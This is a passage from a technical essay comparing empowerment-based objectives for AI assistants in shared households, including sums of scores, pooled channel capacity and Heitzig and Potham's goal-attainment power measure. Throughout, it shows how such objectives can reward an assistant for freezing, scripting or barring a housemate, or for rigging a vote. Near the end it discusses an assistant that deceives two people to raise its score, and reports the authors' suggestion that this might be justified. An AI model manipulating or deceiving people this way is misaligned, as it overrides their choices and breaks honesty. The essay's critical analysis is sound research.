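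Another option is to set a minimum score for each person. Ul Hassan and colleagues describe a proof that, when each of two links must reach a minimum rate, the total is highest either with both at full power or with one at full power and the other using just enough to meet its minimum. For the trolleys at g = 1, a minimum of 0.2 bits would leave Ben with exactly 0.2 and Ann with 0.84. This prevents the assistant from freezing anyone, but the person it would otherwise have frozen gets only the minimum.

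### Two scripts and two bits

So far the assistant has removed Ben's options. If it can instead make people predictable while they keep their options, the sum behaves quite differently:

| What the two people do | Separate lamps | Coins in a jar | Lamp on the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at random | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Ben is frozen, Ann chooses at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
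| Ben is scripted, Ann chooses at random | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Both are scripted | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

In the last entry for the lamp on the stairs, the assistant has trained both people never to touch their switches. Ann's score is still 1 bit, because if she flipped her switch while Ben left his alone, the lamp would change. Ben's score is 1 bit for the same reason. The scores add up to 2 bits, even though the lamp has only two states and nobody is using it.

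Each score is calculated as if one person departs from the script while the other keeps to it. These two situations can't both occur on the same evening, so adding the scores counts the lamp twice. If Ann and Ben both used their supposed control by flipping whenever they felt like it, neither would have any, as in the top row. The sum exceeds the limit that Capdepuy and colleagues place on what two agents can send at once, which is 1 bit for the lamp. For the jar, the limit is 1.5 bits if the two choose independently, so a sum of 2 bits is too high there as well.

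The two people don't have to follow the script perfectly. If both keep to it nine evenings in ten, the sum for the lamp is already 1.06 bits, slightly more than freezing would give. With the trolleys, training both people to push equally hard every time gives a sum of 3.46 bits at any g, twice what freezing gives.

This holds beyond the chosen examples, whenever people act independently and at the same moment. Ben's habits can then affect everyone's score but his own. Each other person's score, computed with Ben's actions averaged together, is never higher than the average of the scores computed for each action separately. So at least one of his actions must leave the others' total at least as high as it is now, and an assistant that can script Ben to take that action never lowers the sum by doing so.

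In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) count the same property as an advantage. They train artificial agents to cooperate and want a reward that doesn't push agents to keep varying their behaviour after finding a good strategy. Empowerment suits this purpose because an agent can act in a very narrow way and still score highly. This is convenient for software agents with a shared task, but when the score is applied to two people in a house, it can't reflect how narrow their lives have become.

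The sum can also rise for good reasons. Capdepuy and colleagues call empowerment a non-zero-sum utility, meaning that one agent's gain need not be another's loss. Giving Ann and Ben a lamp each would raise the total from 0 to 2 bits, and they could use both bits at once. But training them both to leave the old switches alone would also raise the total to 2 bits.

A modeller can remove the reward for scripting by fixing the model of each person in advance, as before, but freezing would still be rewarded in the lamp example. Summing conditional scores, which assume knowledge of what the other person does, works better here. The sum is then 2 bits in all three columns of the table whatever people's habits, and freezing one person always lowers it by 1 bit. In the trolley example, freezing lowers it by 1.73 bits at any g. However, the sum overstates what the two people can do together, and it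 doesn't help with obstruction. At the doorway, persuading Ben to stand elsewhere raises the conditional sum from 1.5 to 2 bits, and if three people want to get through instead of one, barring him altogether raises it from 2.5 to 3.

### A trial of the sum

Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's scores, weighted equally, in their hallway layouts. An assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of the layouts. In those, the assistant maximising the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest.

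Counting the bystander equally helped in about 55 of the 106 layouts. The average gain in those layouts was fairly large, at 0.78 standard deviations (p < 0.001). But if the researchers sorted the layouts by what had happened to the bystander, the improved group was bound to show an improvement, so its p-value is less informative than the number of layouts that improved.

Across the 106 layouts, the bystander also reached significantly more goals than with the user-only assistant, and the user reached significantly fewer. In the layout that Yang and colleagues illustrate, the user lost empowerment too, though both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on whose interests the assistant ought to serve, which the researchers leave open.

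The trial's results are encouraging for the problem of a box left in somebody's way, but the trial provides very little evidence about noise. The study modeled people as acting at random, and under that model making someone predictable could not raise the sum. In the illustrated layout, the assistant could move boxes but not freeze anyone. The trial therefore did not test the cases in which the calculations predict trouble.

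Yang and colleagues call the sum "joint empowerment" and credit it to van der Heiden and colleagues, who use that term for pooled empowerment, a single capacity computed from everyone's actions taken together. Pooled empowerment can lead to a different conclusion about the same house.

### Choosing weights and listing actions

Yang and colleagues name two difficulties with the sum. The first is choosing the weights, since the mathematics doesn't determine how much a bystander should count compared with the user. The second is that the assistant needs to know what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic when there are many of them.

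Suppose the assistant maximises E_A + λE_B, where λ is Ben's weight. With separate lamps, freezing either person lowers the total for any positive λ. With the jar, the total is 0.5 + 0.5λ when both people act at random, 1 when Ben is frozen and λ when Ann is frozen. These totals are equal when λ = 1. At any other value, it is worth freezing whoever has the lower weight, so a weight heavy enough to protect Ben makes it worth freezing Ann.

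In the example of the lamp on the stairs, no weight prevents someone from losing their switch. Both people score zero, and zero times λ is still zero, so freezing Ben always gains one bit. Once λ exceeds 1, the assistant gains more by freezing Ann, so the weight only affects who loses their switch.

Leaving out some of a person's actions has a similar effect to giving that person a low weight. If Ben has four distinct options and the assistant knows about only two, his score can be at most 1 bit instead of 2. The assistant could take away the other two options without changing the sum. This would tend to hurt the bystanders an assistant knows least about, such as visitors or people who get around in a way the designer didn't think of.

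Bits also don't measure how much an option matters. Someone choosing among eight radio stations has 3 bits, and someone choosing whether to leave a room has 1. If only one of these choices could be preserved, maximizing an equally weighted sum would mean preserving the choice of station.

### Companions and villains

Weighted sums of empowerment have a longer history in computer games, where designers want characters that behave sensibly in situations nobody scripted. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, built a companion that follows the player through a simple dungeon. (An NPC is a non-player character, one that the software controls.) At each turn, the companion picks the action that maximises

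α_C E_C + α_P E_P + α_T E_T

E_C is the companion's own expected empowerment and E_P is the player's. E_T is *transfer empowerment*, the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to what the player later observes, and including it keeps the companion close enough to be useful. The method, called *coupled empowerment*, adds the three with weights of 0.2 for the companion, 0.5 for the player and 0.3 for transfer, which the researchers set by experiment.

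The companion shot an enemy that was about to kill the player, followed the player down a narrow corridor it would have avoided based on its own score alone, and tended to stand diagonally from the player, out of the way. When enemies threatened both of them, it saved itself first if the player would only be hurt, but sacrificed itself if the player would otherwise die.

The companion's model of the player gave every action the same probability, including shooting the companion, so the companion sometimes kept out of the player's line of fire as if the player were an enemy. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by removing from the model any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. The player could still take those actions in the game.

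The sign of α_P decides whether the character helps or hinders the player. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) used default weights of 0.5 for the character's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer. On a platform surrounded by lava, the character moved up to the player and blocked the way. When it could also push, it shoved the player into the lava and stopped them from climbing out. When it could heal, it still pushed the player in, but then healed them just enough to keep them alive and too weak to escape. Keeping the player alive raised the character's own empowerment because it could affect a living player. With less weight on its own empowerment, it let the player die.

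The other weights also changed how the agent behaved. With the default weights and a ranged weapon, it stayed in its own area and shot the player only if they entered. With a lower weight on its own score and a weight of −1 on the player's, it chased the player.

Both studies use scenes that the researchers designed, so they show what behaviour the formula can produce but not how often it does so. They also show how much the behaviour depends on a few numbers. The transfer term needs care outside games because it rewards an assistant for being able to affect what a person observes, whether or not the person wants that.

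The helpful companion's formula has no term for the enemies, so their deaths don't lower its score. The player wants this in a dungeon. But a bystander whom the designer leaves out of the sum also has zero weight, and is safe only as long as nobody in the sum would gain from the bystander's absence.

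## Pooling everyone's actions into one channel

When two people both keep to a script, a sum of individual scores counts the lamp on the stairs twice. Treating Ann and Ben as two inputs to a single channel avoids this. *Pooled empowerment* is the capacity of that channel:

Pooled empowerment = max I(A,B;R)

R is now one outcome for the whole group, and the maximum covers Ben's ways of choosing as well as Ann's. If we assume for now that they choose independently, the lamp gives 1 bit, because it has two states and they can produce either.

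The chain rule shows how this relates to the individual scores:

I(A,B;R) = I(A;R) + I(B;R|A)

When Ann and Ben choose independently, I(B;R|A) is at least as large as I(B;R), so the outcome gives at least as much information about their two choices together as the sum of what it gives about each. When both choose at random, pooling gives 2 bits for the separate lamps, 1.5 for the coins in the jar and 1 for the lamp on the stairs. The separate scores add up to 2, 1 and 0 bits respectively.

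Pooling removes the assistant's reward for scripting anyone in the pool. The formula maximises over Ben's choices, so his real habits no longer appear in it, and training him to leave his switch alone doesn't change the score. People outside the pool aren't protected. Suppose a lodger who isn't in the pool has a third switch for the same lamp and flips it at random. Ann and Ben's pooled score drops to zero, and the assistant can raise it to one bit by scripting or freezing the lodger. The modeller should also leave the assistant's actions out of the pool, or the assistant could raise the score by giving itself more control.

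A pooled score needs an outcome that the group shares. Shah and colleagues decided against a shared receiver because each of their agents tries to control only its own future.

### Joint empowerment among trained agents

Van der Heiden and colleagues define "joint empowerment" as the largest mutual information between all the agents' combined actions and the next state, and describe it as the empowerment of the group "seen as a single organism". Yang and colleagues use the same name for a sum, so the 2020 results are not evidence for the sum. The hallway trial didn't test pooling.

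Van der Heiden and colleagues wanted agents that react to their partners instead of relying on their partners' habits. Ideally, they would have rewarded each agent's influence on every other agent's next action, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. Joint empowerment needs only one calculation for the whole group, so they added it to the task reward as a cheaper substitute. They compared the result with MADDPG, a standard method for training cooperating agents, in simulations with three agents or three cars:

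| Task | Measure | MADDPG | With joint empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching three different landmarks | Success | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| Reaching three different landmarks | Collisions | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| Driving through junctions | Collisions | 12.7% | 5.6% |
| Driving among obstacles | Collisions | 31.9% | 12.4% |

According to the researchers, agents about to collide have little room to manoeuvre, so their joint empowerment is low and the extra reward keeps them apart. The differences are large, although the published figures don't show how much results varied between training runs. The results also provide little evidence about bystanders, because all the agents worked for a shared reward and none could freeze another.

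The follow-up by van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation*, tests only a reward for one agent's influence on another's actions and doesn't include joint empowerment. The reward made performance worse on the simplest task and better on the hardest.

### Why removing options can't raise the score

Suppose an assistant removes some of Ben's actions and changes nothing else. Any probability distribution over actions that Ann and Ben can still use was available to them before, since they could have given the removed actions a probability of zero. It gives the same mutual information as before, because p(r|a,b) is unchanged for the remaining actions. The new maximum is therefore taken over a subset of the earlier distributions, so it can't be higher than the old one.

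The same argument works for any number of people. It also applies to disconnecting Ben's switch, because the lamp then behaves as if he never touched it, which was already one of his options.

The score doesn't have to fall, however:

| | Both free | Ben frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lamps | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Coins in a jar | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Lamp on the stairs | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the example of the lamp on the stairs, the sum of separate scores rewarded freezing Ben. The pooled score neither rewards nor discourages it.

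The most that freezing can cost follows from the chain rule with the names swapped:

I(A,B;R) = I(B;R) + I(A;R|B)

The last term is an average over Ben's actions, so at least one of them leaves Ann with at least that much information. If the assistant restricts Ben to that action, the pooled score drops by at most I(B;R), the information the outcome gives about Ben's choice while Ann is also choosing. On the stairs, I(B;R) is zero because Ann's flips completely hide Ben's. Pooling therefore protects Ben least when other people's actions hide his own.

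When the interference is only partial, pooling can reverse the assistant's incentive. If Ann and Ben push the same trolley, each with a power of 10, and the measurement error is 1, their pooled score is ½ log₂ 21, or 2.20 bits. Holding Ben still reduces the pooled score to 1.73 bits but raises the sum of their separate scores.

Pooling also helps when Ben is in the way. Suppose the outcome at the doorway shows where both people are, so there are three possible results: Ben is in the doorway, Ann has gone through, or the doorway is clear and Ann has stayed. The pooled score is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and barring Ben reduces it to 1 bit. If a neighbour also wants to get through, there are five possible results, and barring Ben reduces the pooled score from 2.32 bits to 2, whereas barring him increased the sum in that case.

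But barring Ben reduces the pooled empowerment by less as the group grows. If ten people want to use the doorway, the loss is only 0.0014 bits. An assistant that also gave slight weight to saving electricity or finishing its work sooner might bar him for that reason alone.

### Moving control from one person to another

The proof assumes that the environment stays the same, but an assistant's purpose is usually to change it. Suppose Ann and Ben have separate lamps, and the assistant moves Ben's switch into Ann's locked bedroom. The pooled score is still 2 bits, but Ann now has all the control. If the assistant also replaces that switch with a four-setting dimmer, the score rises to 3 bits and Ben still has no control.

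The proof also doesn't cover removing a person. Suppose Ann and Ben fill a walled corridor two tiles long. Neither can move, so their pooled score is zero. If the assistant removes Ben, Ann can reach either tile, so the score rises to 1 bit. The proof would apply only if leaving the corridor had been one of Ben's options.

A single total doesn't show how much of the control each person could have. Capdepuy and colleagues describe this with a *capacity region*, which is the set of all pairs of rates that two people can achieve through one channel. A rate is the amount of information someone can send per use, over many uses and with almost no errors. If x is Ann's rate and y is Ben's, then for any given pair of independent habits

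x ≤ I(A;R|B)

y ≤ I(B;R|A)

x + y ≤ I(A,B;R)

*On the Power of Cooperation* (2014) credits this result to Rudolf Ahlswede and Henry Liao. The full region contains every pair that some choice of habits allows, and all averages of such pairs.

In all three examples, Ann and Ben can each send up to 1 bit, but the examples differ in how much both can send at once. With separate lamps, each can send a full bit. With the jar, their rates can add up to at most 1.5 bits, so if Ann sends 1 bit, Ben can send half a bit. On the stairs, the total is at most 1 bit, so anything Ben sends reduces Ann's maximum by the same amount. Freezing Ben leaves that total at 1 bit but rules out every pair of rates in which his is above zero. Reporting the region of possible rate pairs would therefore show Ben's loss, which the pooled score does not reflect.

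The region can still make control look easier than it is. Sending 1 bit and half a bit through the jar relies on codes that allow one message to be decoded and subtracted, as radio engineers do, and housemates putting money in a jar don't use such codes.

### Taking turns with a shared signal

Two people can avoid some interference without a code if they both see the same signal, such as the date, before they act. Capdepuy and colleagues call this shared knowledge *common information*. On the stairs, Ben could leave his switch alone on odd dates, and Ann could leave hers alone on even ones. Each would then average 0.5 bits, as they did when they alternated who went last.

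Without a shared signal, they do much worse. If they want equal shares, their best plan is for each to flip the switch independently about one evening in eight. The lamp then gives only 0.21 bits about each person's action.

Taking turns changes how people share the channel but doesn't increase the total information about their own choices. Capdepuy and colleagues prove this by writing C for the signal and bounding I(A,B;R|C). For any particular value of C, Ann and Ben choose independently, so the information can't exceed the pooled score for independent choices. I(A,B;R|C) is the average of this information over signals, so it can't exceed that score either.

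The pooled score doesn't measure the gain from taking turns. The lamp on the stairs scores 1 bit whether Ann and Ben have agreed on a calendar, get in each other's way every evening, or have left everything to Ann. An assistant guided by this score would have no reason to suggest the calendar.

### Choosing as if they were one person

So far, the maximum has covered only independent choices. If it covers every joint distribution of choices, p(a,b), it gives the capacity Ann and Ben would have if one person controlled both their actions. Capdepuy and colleagues call the independent version "total capacity" and the coordinated version "joint capacity". Van der Heiden and colleagues write the group's behaviour as a list of individual policies, which fits the independent version, but they also compare the group to a single organism, which fits the coordinated version better.

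In the jar example, coordination raises the pooled score from 1.5 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.585. When Ann and Ben choose independently at random, a total of 1 comes up half the time. If they match each other's choice two-thirds of the time, the totals 0, 1 and 2 become equally likely, which gives the maximum score for three outcomes.

Capdepuy and colleagues use the two capacities to define three classes of interference:

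- **Non-interfering:** coordination raises neither the pooled score nor the rates that people can achieve. Separate lamps are an example.
- **Weakly interfering:** the two capacities are equal, but a shared signal makes new pairs of rates possible. The lamp on the stairs is in this class.
- **Strongly interfering:** coordination raises the pooled score, and a shared signal also makes new pairs of rates possible.

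A small change in what people can do may move them from one class to another. When Ann and Ben stand side by side in the long corridor and can only step left or right, they don't interfere in this sense, and their pooled score is 2 bits. If they can also stay put, they interfere strongly, and their score is 2.5 bits when they choose independently and 2.58 when they coordinate.

Capdepuy and colleagues' main example of strong interference works like a two-person vote. Suppose Ann and Ben vote on whether to leave the heating on, with a coin toss settling any disagreement. If they vote independently, their pooled score is 0.5 bits. They can reach the coordinated score of 1 bit only by always voting the same way.

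In this example, none of that bit comes from choices that Ann and Ben make separately. If a shared signal determines both their votes, whoever chooses the signal has the control. That could be Ann, if Ben has agreed to follow her, or it could be the assistant. The pooled score is 1 bit in either case.

Each version of the score therefore has a drawback. An assistant maximising the coordinated version gains nothing by helping Ann and Ben agree, because the score already assumes that they can act as one. With the independent version, it gains half a bit by rigging Ben's vote so that it always copies Ann's. The proof about removed options doesn't rule this out, because Ben's vote now depends on hers.

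Coordination can much more than double the pooled score, although Capdepuy and colleagues found no case where it more than doubled when they searched many small channels. Suppose a jukebox holds 1,024 songs, and Ann and Ben each name one. If they name the same song, the jukebox plays it; otherwise it plays one at random. Coordinated choices give 10 bits, while independent choices always give less than 1.6 bits, because two people who haven't conferred rarely agree on a song unless they stick to very few. A modeller who used the coordinated version for two strangers would therefore greatly overstate their pooled score.

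### How little coordination it takes

A small amount of coordination can raise the pooled score by more than the information the actions share. In the jar example, Capdepuy and colleagues found that the best joint pattern makes Ann's and Ben's actions share about 0.082 bits of information but raises the score by 0.085. They didn't know why the gain was larger.

The difference is proportionally much larger when coordination is weaker. If Ann and Ben match on 52 per cent of days instead of 50, their actions share only 0.0012 bits of information, but the pooled score rises by 0.019 bits, about 16 times as much. For small increases in matching above 50 per cent, the score rises in proportion to the increase, while the shared information rises with the square of the increase.

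Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2015), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Cooperation (Extended Version)*, prove a general result of this kind. They add a "cooperation facilitator", which receives part of each sender's message in advance and sends a few bits back to each sender. They show that whenever coordinated choices do better than independent ones, the first tiny amount of help gives a disproportionately large gain. Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2016), in *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC*, add a technical condition and give the jar's channel as an example that meets it.

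Their formulas also apply to the trolley. If the facilitator sends Ann and Ben 0.01 bits each per push, the pooled score can rise by about 0.11 bits. If Ann and Ben talk directly instead, the gain can't exceed the number of bits they exchange, according to *On the Power of Cooperation*.

An assistant that knew Ann's and Ben's plans could easily act as the facilitator. But it would have to learn those plans before they act, and both would have to adjust their actions to its hints. Engineers design radio transmitters to work this way, but Ann and Ben would have to agree to it.

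## Counting attainable goals and favouring people with least power

A pooled score doesn't show who holds the control, and a plain sum doesn't change when a bit moves from one person to another. Heitzig and Potham propose a measure that addresses both problems. They score each person by the goals that person could attain, not by channel capacity, and combine the scores with a formula that gives the most weight to whoever has the least power. They first proposed it in August 2025, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. The equations below come from a revised version that they derived from explicit axioms in August 2026.

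### One person's power

A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the lamp is on. The first step is to calculate how likely a person would be to attain each possible goal if they pursued it:

C(s, g) = 1 if state s already satisfies goal g

C(s, g) = γ × (expected value of C in the next state) otherwise

If the world ends in a state that doesn't satisfy the goal, C is 0. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so a goal attained later counts for a little less. The assistant needs a model of how people act when they have a given goal, but it doesn't need to know which goal anyone has.

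The expected value assumes that the person pursues g and that the assistant follows its own policy. It averages everyone else's behaviour over all the goals they might have. Ben therefore affects Ann's score through this average, much as he affected her channel capacity through p(b).

The second step combines the goals into one person's power, in bits:

I = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ

Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, the same as their empowerment if the k goals are k distinct outcomes. Several axioms lead to this formula. Relabelling goals or adding one the person can't reach must not change their power. When someone faces two unrelated situations at once, their total power must be the sum of their power in each, which is why the formula has a logarithm.

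The exponent ζ comes from an axiom about reliability. If a person becomes less able to attain a goal that was already hard for them, and more able by the same amount to attain an easier one, their power must rise. This requires ζ to be above 1. With ζ = 2, two goals the person is certain to attain add 2 to the sum, while four goals they each have a 50% chance of attaining add 4 × (½)² = 1.

Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 because of the values it gives in three simple cases with k possible outcomes. A person who can choose any outcome has log₂ k bits of power. If one outcome is certain whatever the person does, they have 0 bits. If every outcome is equally likely whatever they do, they have −log₂ k bits, which Heitzig and Potham interpret as "nature" having all the power. In a shared house, much of the randomness attributed to nature may come from a housemate's choices.

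These three values leave out Heitzig and Potham's requirement that every state satisfy at least one goal. With that requirement, the present state always adds 1 to the sum and a person's power can't be negative.

Whether people attain a goal depends on how they actually behave, so the measure can also account for their mistakes. Channel capacity never falls when someone gets more distinct options, but a person facing a very long menu often picks the wrong item. In Heitzig and Potham's model of an error-prone chooser, the best menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, where β measures how reliably the person chooses. This is about 19 items when β = 3 and ζ = 2.

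### Combining people's scores

The third step combines the individual scores into one number for the group:

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξI_h)

I_h is the power of person h, and the positive number ξ sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. Each person adds 2^(−ξI_h) to the sum, and a larger sum means a lower P. With ξ = 1, someone with 0 bits of power adds 1, someone with 1 bit adds a half, and someone with 10 bits adds about a thousandth.

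Suppose Ann and Ben have 1 bit each and ξ = 1. Then P = −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If the assistant moves Ben's bit to Ann, P = −log₂(¼ + 1), or about −0.32. A plain sum of their bits would be 2 in both cases. Giving Ann more power would bring P closer to 0, but P would stay below 0 because Ben's term inside the logarithm is already 1.

Two axioms lead to this behaviour. *Inequality aversion* requires P to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, as long as the weaker person doesn't overtake the other. *Limited trade-off* requires that some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to another who started with equal power. Heitzig and Potham's other requirements on how P ranks situations allow three kinds of formula. One is the plain sum of people's bits, which either axiom alone rules out.

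Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k others who start with 1 bit each can't make up for one person's drop from 1 bit to 0, provided k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this guarantee holds against gains to only one other person. If two others both rise above 2 bits, P goes up even though the third person has dropped to 0. With ξ = 3, the guarantee holds against gains to as many as seven others.

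Smaller losses are easier to offset. The 2025 version gives approximate exchange rates for ξ = 1. By these rates, if someone loses one of 20 options, two extra options for another person with 20 would make up for the loss, as would five extra options for someone with 40.

P also depends on who is counted. Each person adds a positive term to the sum, so leaving someone out always raises P. With Ann and Ben at 1 bit each, P is 0, but if the modeller leaves Ben off the list, P rises to 1. Heitzig and Potham expect it to be difficult to decide who counts as human in very large settings. Even in a house, the assistant must not be able to change the list of people counted.

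The last step combines P over time and over uncertain futures:

L(s_t) = −log₂ E[(Σ_{u≥t} γ_r^(u−t) 2^(−ηP(s_u)))^ρ]

The discount γ_r makes later moments count for less. The positive parameters η and ρ penalise uneven power over time and uncertainty about the future. The assistant picks actions with a better L more often, rather than always picking the best one, because the measure may have missed something that matters.

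The order of these steps affects whether the assistant encourages people to take turns. Suppose that every evening either Ann or Ben is the last to set the lamp, and each evening's goals concern only that evening. P is the same whoever goes last, so L is equally high whether they alternate or Ann always goes last. Heitzig and Potham's appendix describes an alternative that combines each person's power over time before combining people. This version ranks taking turns higher when ξ = 2 and η = ρ = 1, but not when all three are 1.

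### The lamp on the stairs, scored by goals

We can test whether the new measure still rewards restricting Ben by using the lamp on the stairs, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and no discounting. Ann and Ben each have three possible goals: the present state, the lamp being on later, and the lamp being off later. The following results are calculations from Heitzig and Potham's definitions, not published findings.

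When both people are free, neither knows what the other will do. Ann succeeds half the time, whether she wants the lamp on or off. Her sum is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5, which gives her log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. Ben's sum is also 1.5, so P = −log₂(1/1.5 + 1/1.5), or about −0.415.

Suppose the assistant trains Ben never to touch his switch, and Ann knows this. She can attain either lamp goal with certainty, so her sum is 3 and her power is 1.58 bits. Ben's power stays at 0.58 bits, because Ann wants the same lamp state as he does half the time, so the lamp is still in the state he wants half the time. P rises to −log₂(1/3 + 1/1.5) = 0. Ann gains power and Ben loses none, so the assistant still has a reason to script him.

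| Situation | Ann's power (bits) | Ben's power (bits) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both free | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.415 |
| Ben scripted or frozen | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Ann learns Ben's move before she acts | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Both scripted never to flip | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A separate lamp for each, with goals only about their own | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.585 |

Giving each person a lamp is best, but that may not be possible. The three situations in the middle rows have the same score, so an assistant guided by P has no reason to prefer telling Ann about Ben's plans to removing his switch.

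Changing ξ doesn't help. Heitzig and Potham make it an axiom that the formula rises whenever one person gains and nobody loses, and any such formula must rank the scripted house above the free one. A stronger aversion to inequality even increases the reward, from 0.415 bits at ξ = 1 to 0.83 bits at ξ = 3, because it gives more weight to raising Ann from her low starting point.

The result in the fourth row has a different cause. When both people are scripted, the lamp always stays off and neither person decides anything. Each still has 1 bit, because "off" is one of their possible goals and they attain it with certainty. With ζ = 2, one certain outcome scores higher than two outcomes with even odds, whether or not anybody chose it.

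This effect is stronger if the present state doesn't count as an attained goal. In the 2025 version, each course of events satisfies exactly one goal, so only the two lamp goals remain. P is then −2 when both people are free, −1.32 when only Ben is scripted and −1 when both are scripted, so the assistant would prefer a lamp that nobody ever uses to one that Ann controls.

The new measure does correct one fault of channel capacity. Channel capacity counts everything a scripted person could do if they broke the script, which is why two scripts gave two bits from a single lamp. The new measure instead depends on what people would actually do to reach a goal. If Ben has his own lamp but training stops him from using it even when he wants light, his power falls from 1.58 bits to 1 and P falls from 0.585 to 0.26. Scripting therefore counts as a loss, exactly as freezing does, provided that Ben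 controlled something to begin with.

### Noise counts twice

Heitzig and Potham prove a result that shows how their measure treats noise. For a single choice by a fully rational person whose goals are the individual outcomes, leaving out the present state, power is at least

max over p(a) of [I(A;R) − (ζ − 1) H(R|A)]

H(R|A), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the person's action is known, is already subtracted once in mutual information, so with ζ = 2 it is subtracted twice. On the stairs, when Ben flips at random, mutual information is 0 and H(R|A) is 1 bit. The expression is then 0 − 1 = −1 bit, which is Ann's power without the present state. Making Ben predictable raises her capacity by 1 bit, from 0 to 1, and her power by 2 bits, from −1 to 1.

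With capacity, making Ben more predictable gained little until he was already fairly predictable. With the goal-based score, again counting the present state, reducing his flips from 50 to 40 per cent of evenings gains Ann about 0.20 bits, as much as reducing them from 10 per cent to zero. An assistant would therefore benefit from nudging even an erratic housemate to be slightly more predictable.

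Ann's gain can also outweigh a loss of power for Ben. In the example of the coins in the jar, suppose the goals are the present state and the three possible totals. When both people are free, each has 0.81 bits of power and P is −0.19. Freezing Ben lowers his power to 0.58 bits and raises Ann's to 1.58, and P rises to 0. Freezing him left the plain sum of capacities unchanged, so in this case the formula designed to protect the weaker person is worse for him.

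Ben fares better in the example of the doorway he blocks half the time. Suppose his goals are to be in the doorway or out of it, and Ann's are to be on one side or the other, with the present state as an extra goal for each. Barring Ben from the doorway then lowers P from 0.36 to 0.26. But if a neighbour also wants to get through, barring Ben raises P from −0.29 to −0.22. Adding the neighbour also reversed the result for the plain sum. Raising ξ to 3 doesn't reverse the result for P, because someone barred from the doorway still attains the goal of being out of it and so never falls to 0 bits.

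All these figures depend on the list of goals. If Ann and Ben have separate lamps but each goal specifies the state of both, whether one person reaches a goal depends partly on the other's choice. P is then 0 whether both are free, Ben is scripted, or both are scripted, so the measure no longer protects Ben's use of his own lamp. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the goal list can distort the result, for instance when it divides one kind of goal into many variants. One remedy they suggest is to make every possible state a goal, but in this example doing so removes Ben's protection.

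### Heitzig and Potham on conflicts between people

Heitzig and Potham's main answer to unpredictability is that people already coordinate through social norms. The supplement to the 2025 version gives the example of drivers, who will mostly keep right if they expect others to, since collisions reduce their power. An assistant that knows this will keep right too, and may commit to doing so in advance. Everyone benefits from predictability in this case, and drivers lose very little by keeping to one side.

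The assistant's own behaviour can also be noise from a person's point of view. Heitzig and Potham show that, with one rational human, an assistant does at least as well by openly committing to the plan it would have followed anyway, because the human can then plan around it.

Their second answer is inequality aversion. If an assistant divides a resource between two people, and power grows in proportion to the resource or more slowly, an equal split gives the highest P. An unequal split can give a higher P when power grows fast enough with the resource. In the supplement's example, a person with a share m of the resource has m² bits of power, and with ξ = 1 the assistant gives everything to one person. That gives a P of −0.58, while an equal split would give each person a quarter of a bit and a P of −0.75. Control of a single lamp is also hard to split, which is why inequality aversion did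 so little for Ben on the stairs.

The supplement also describes an assistant that lies. Two people can each cooperate or defect, and their chances of attaining their own goals are:

| What they do | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If people have correct beliefs about each other, the stable outcomes are those in which one cooperates and the other defects. The assistant instead convinces each person that the other will defect. Each then cooperates, because that appears to give them a 1/3 chance rather than 1/6, and both end up with a 3/4 chance. With ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and no present-state goal, P rises from −3.32 to −1.83.

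This is scripting by deception, because both people keep all their options while the assistant controls what they do by controlling what they believe. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better result might justify it. They say it isn't clear whether such side effects in general are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase aggregate human power. That defence assumes that P measures aggregate power correctly, which the lamp example gives some reason to doubt. Heitzig and Potham also propose penalising any gap between what people believe about each other and what the assistant's model predicts. This would discourage the lie, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from making Ben predictable and then telling Ann the truth about it.

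Heitzig and Potham say they haven't studied how people affect each other's power, and they call for game theory and experiments on the question. The experiment in the 2025 version had only one human. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the human's way.

An older project on power as the ability to attain goals suggests that conflict will remain under any such measure. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* reports that the project proved power is scarce in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss. The project had only a partial result for the opposite case, in which everyone receives the same payoff.

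### What attainment implies about channel capacity

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two kinds of measure with a chain of inequalities:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ channel capacity

*Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the person's goal and what then happens, so it measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching events. *Directed information* is the information that the person's actual behaviour carries into later states. The capacity at the end of the chain is the most information that any behaviour could carry into those states.

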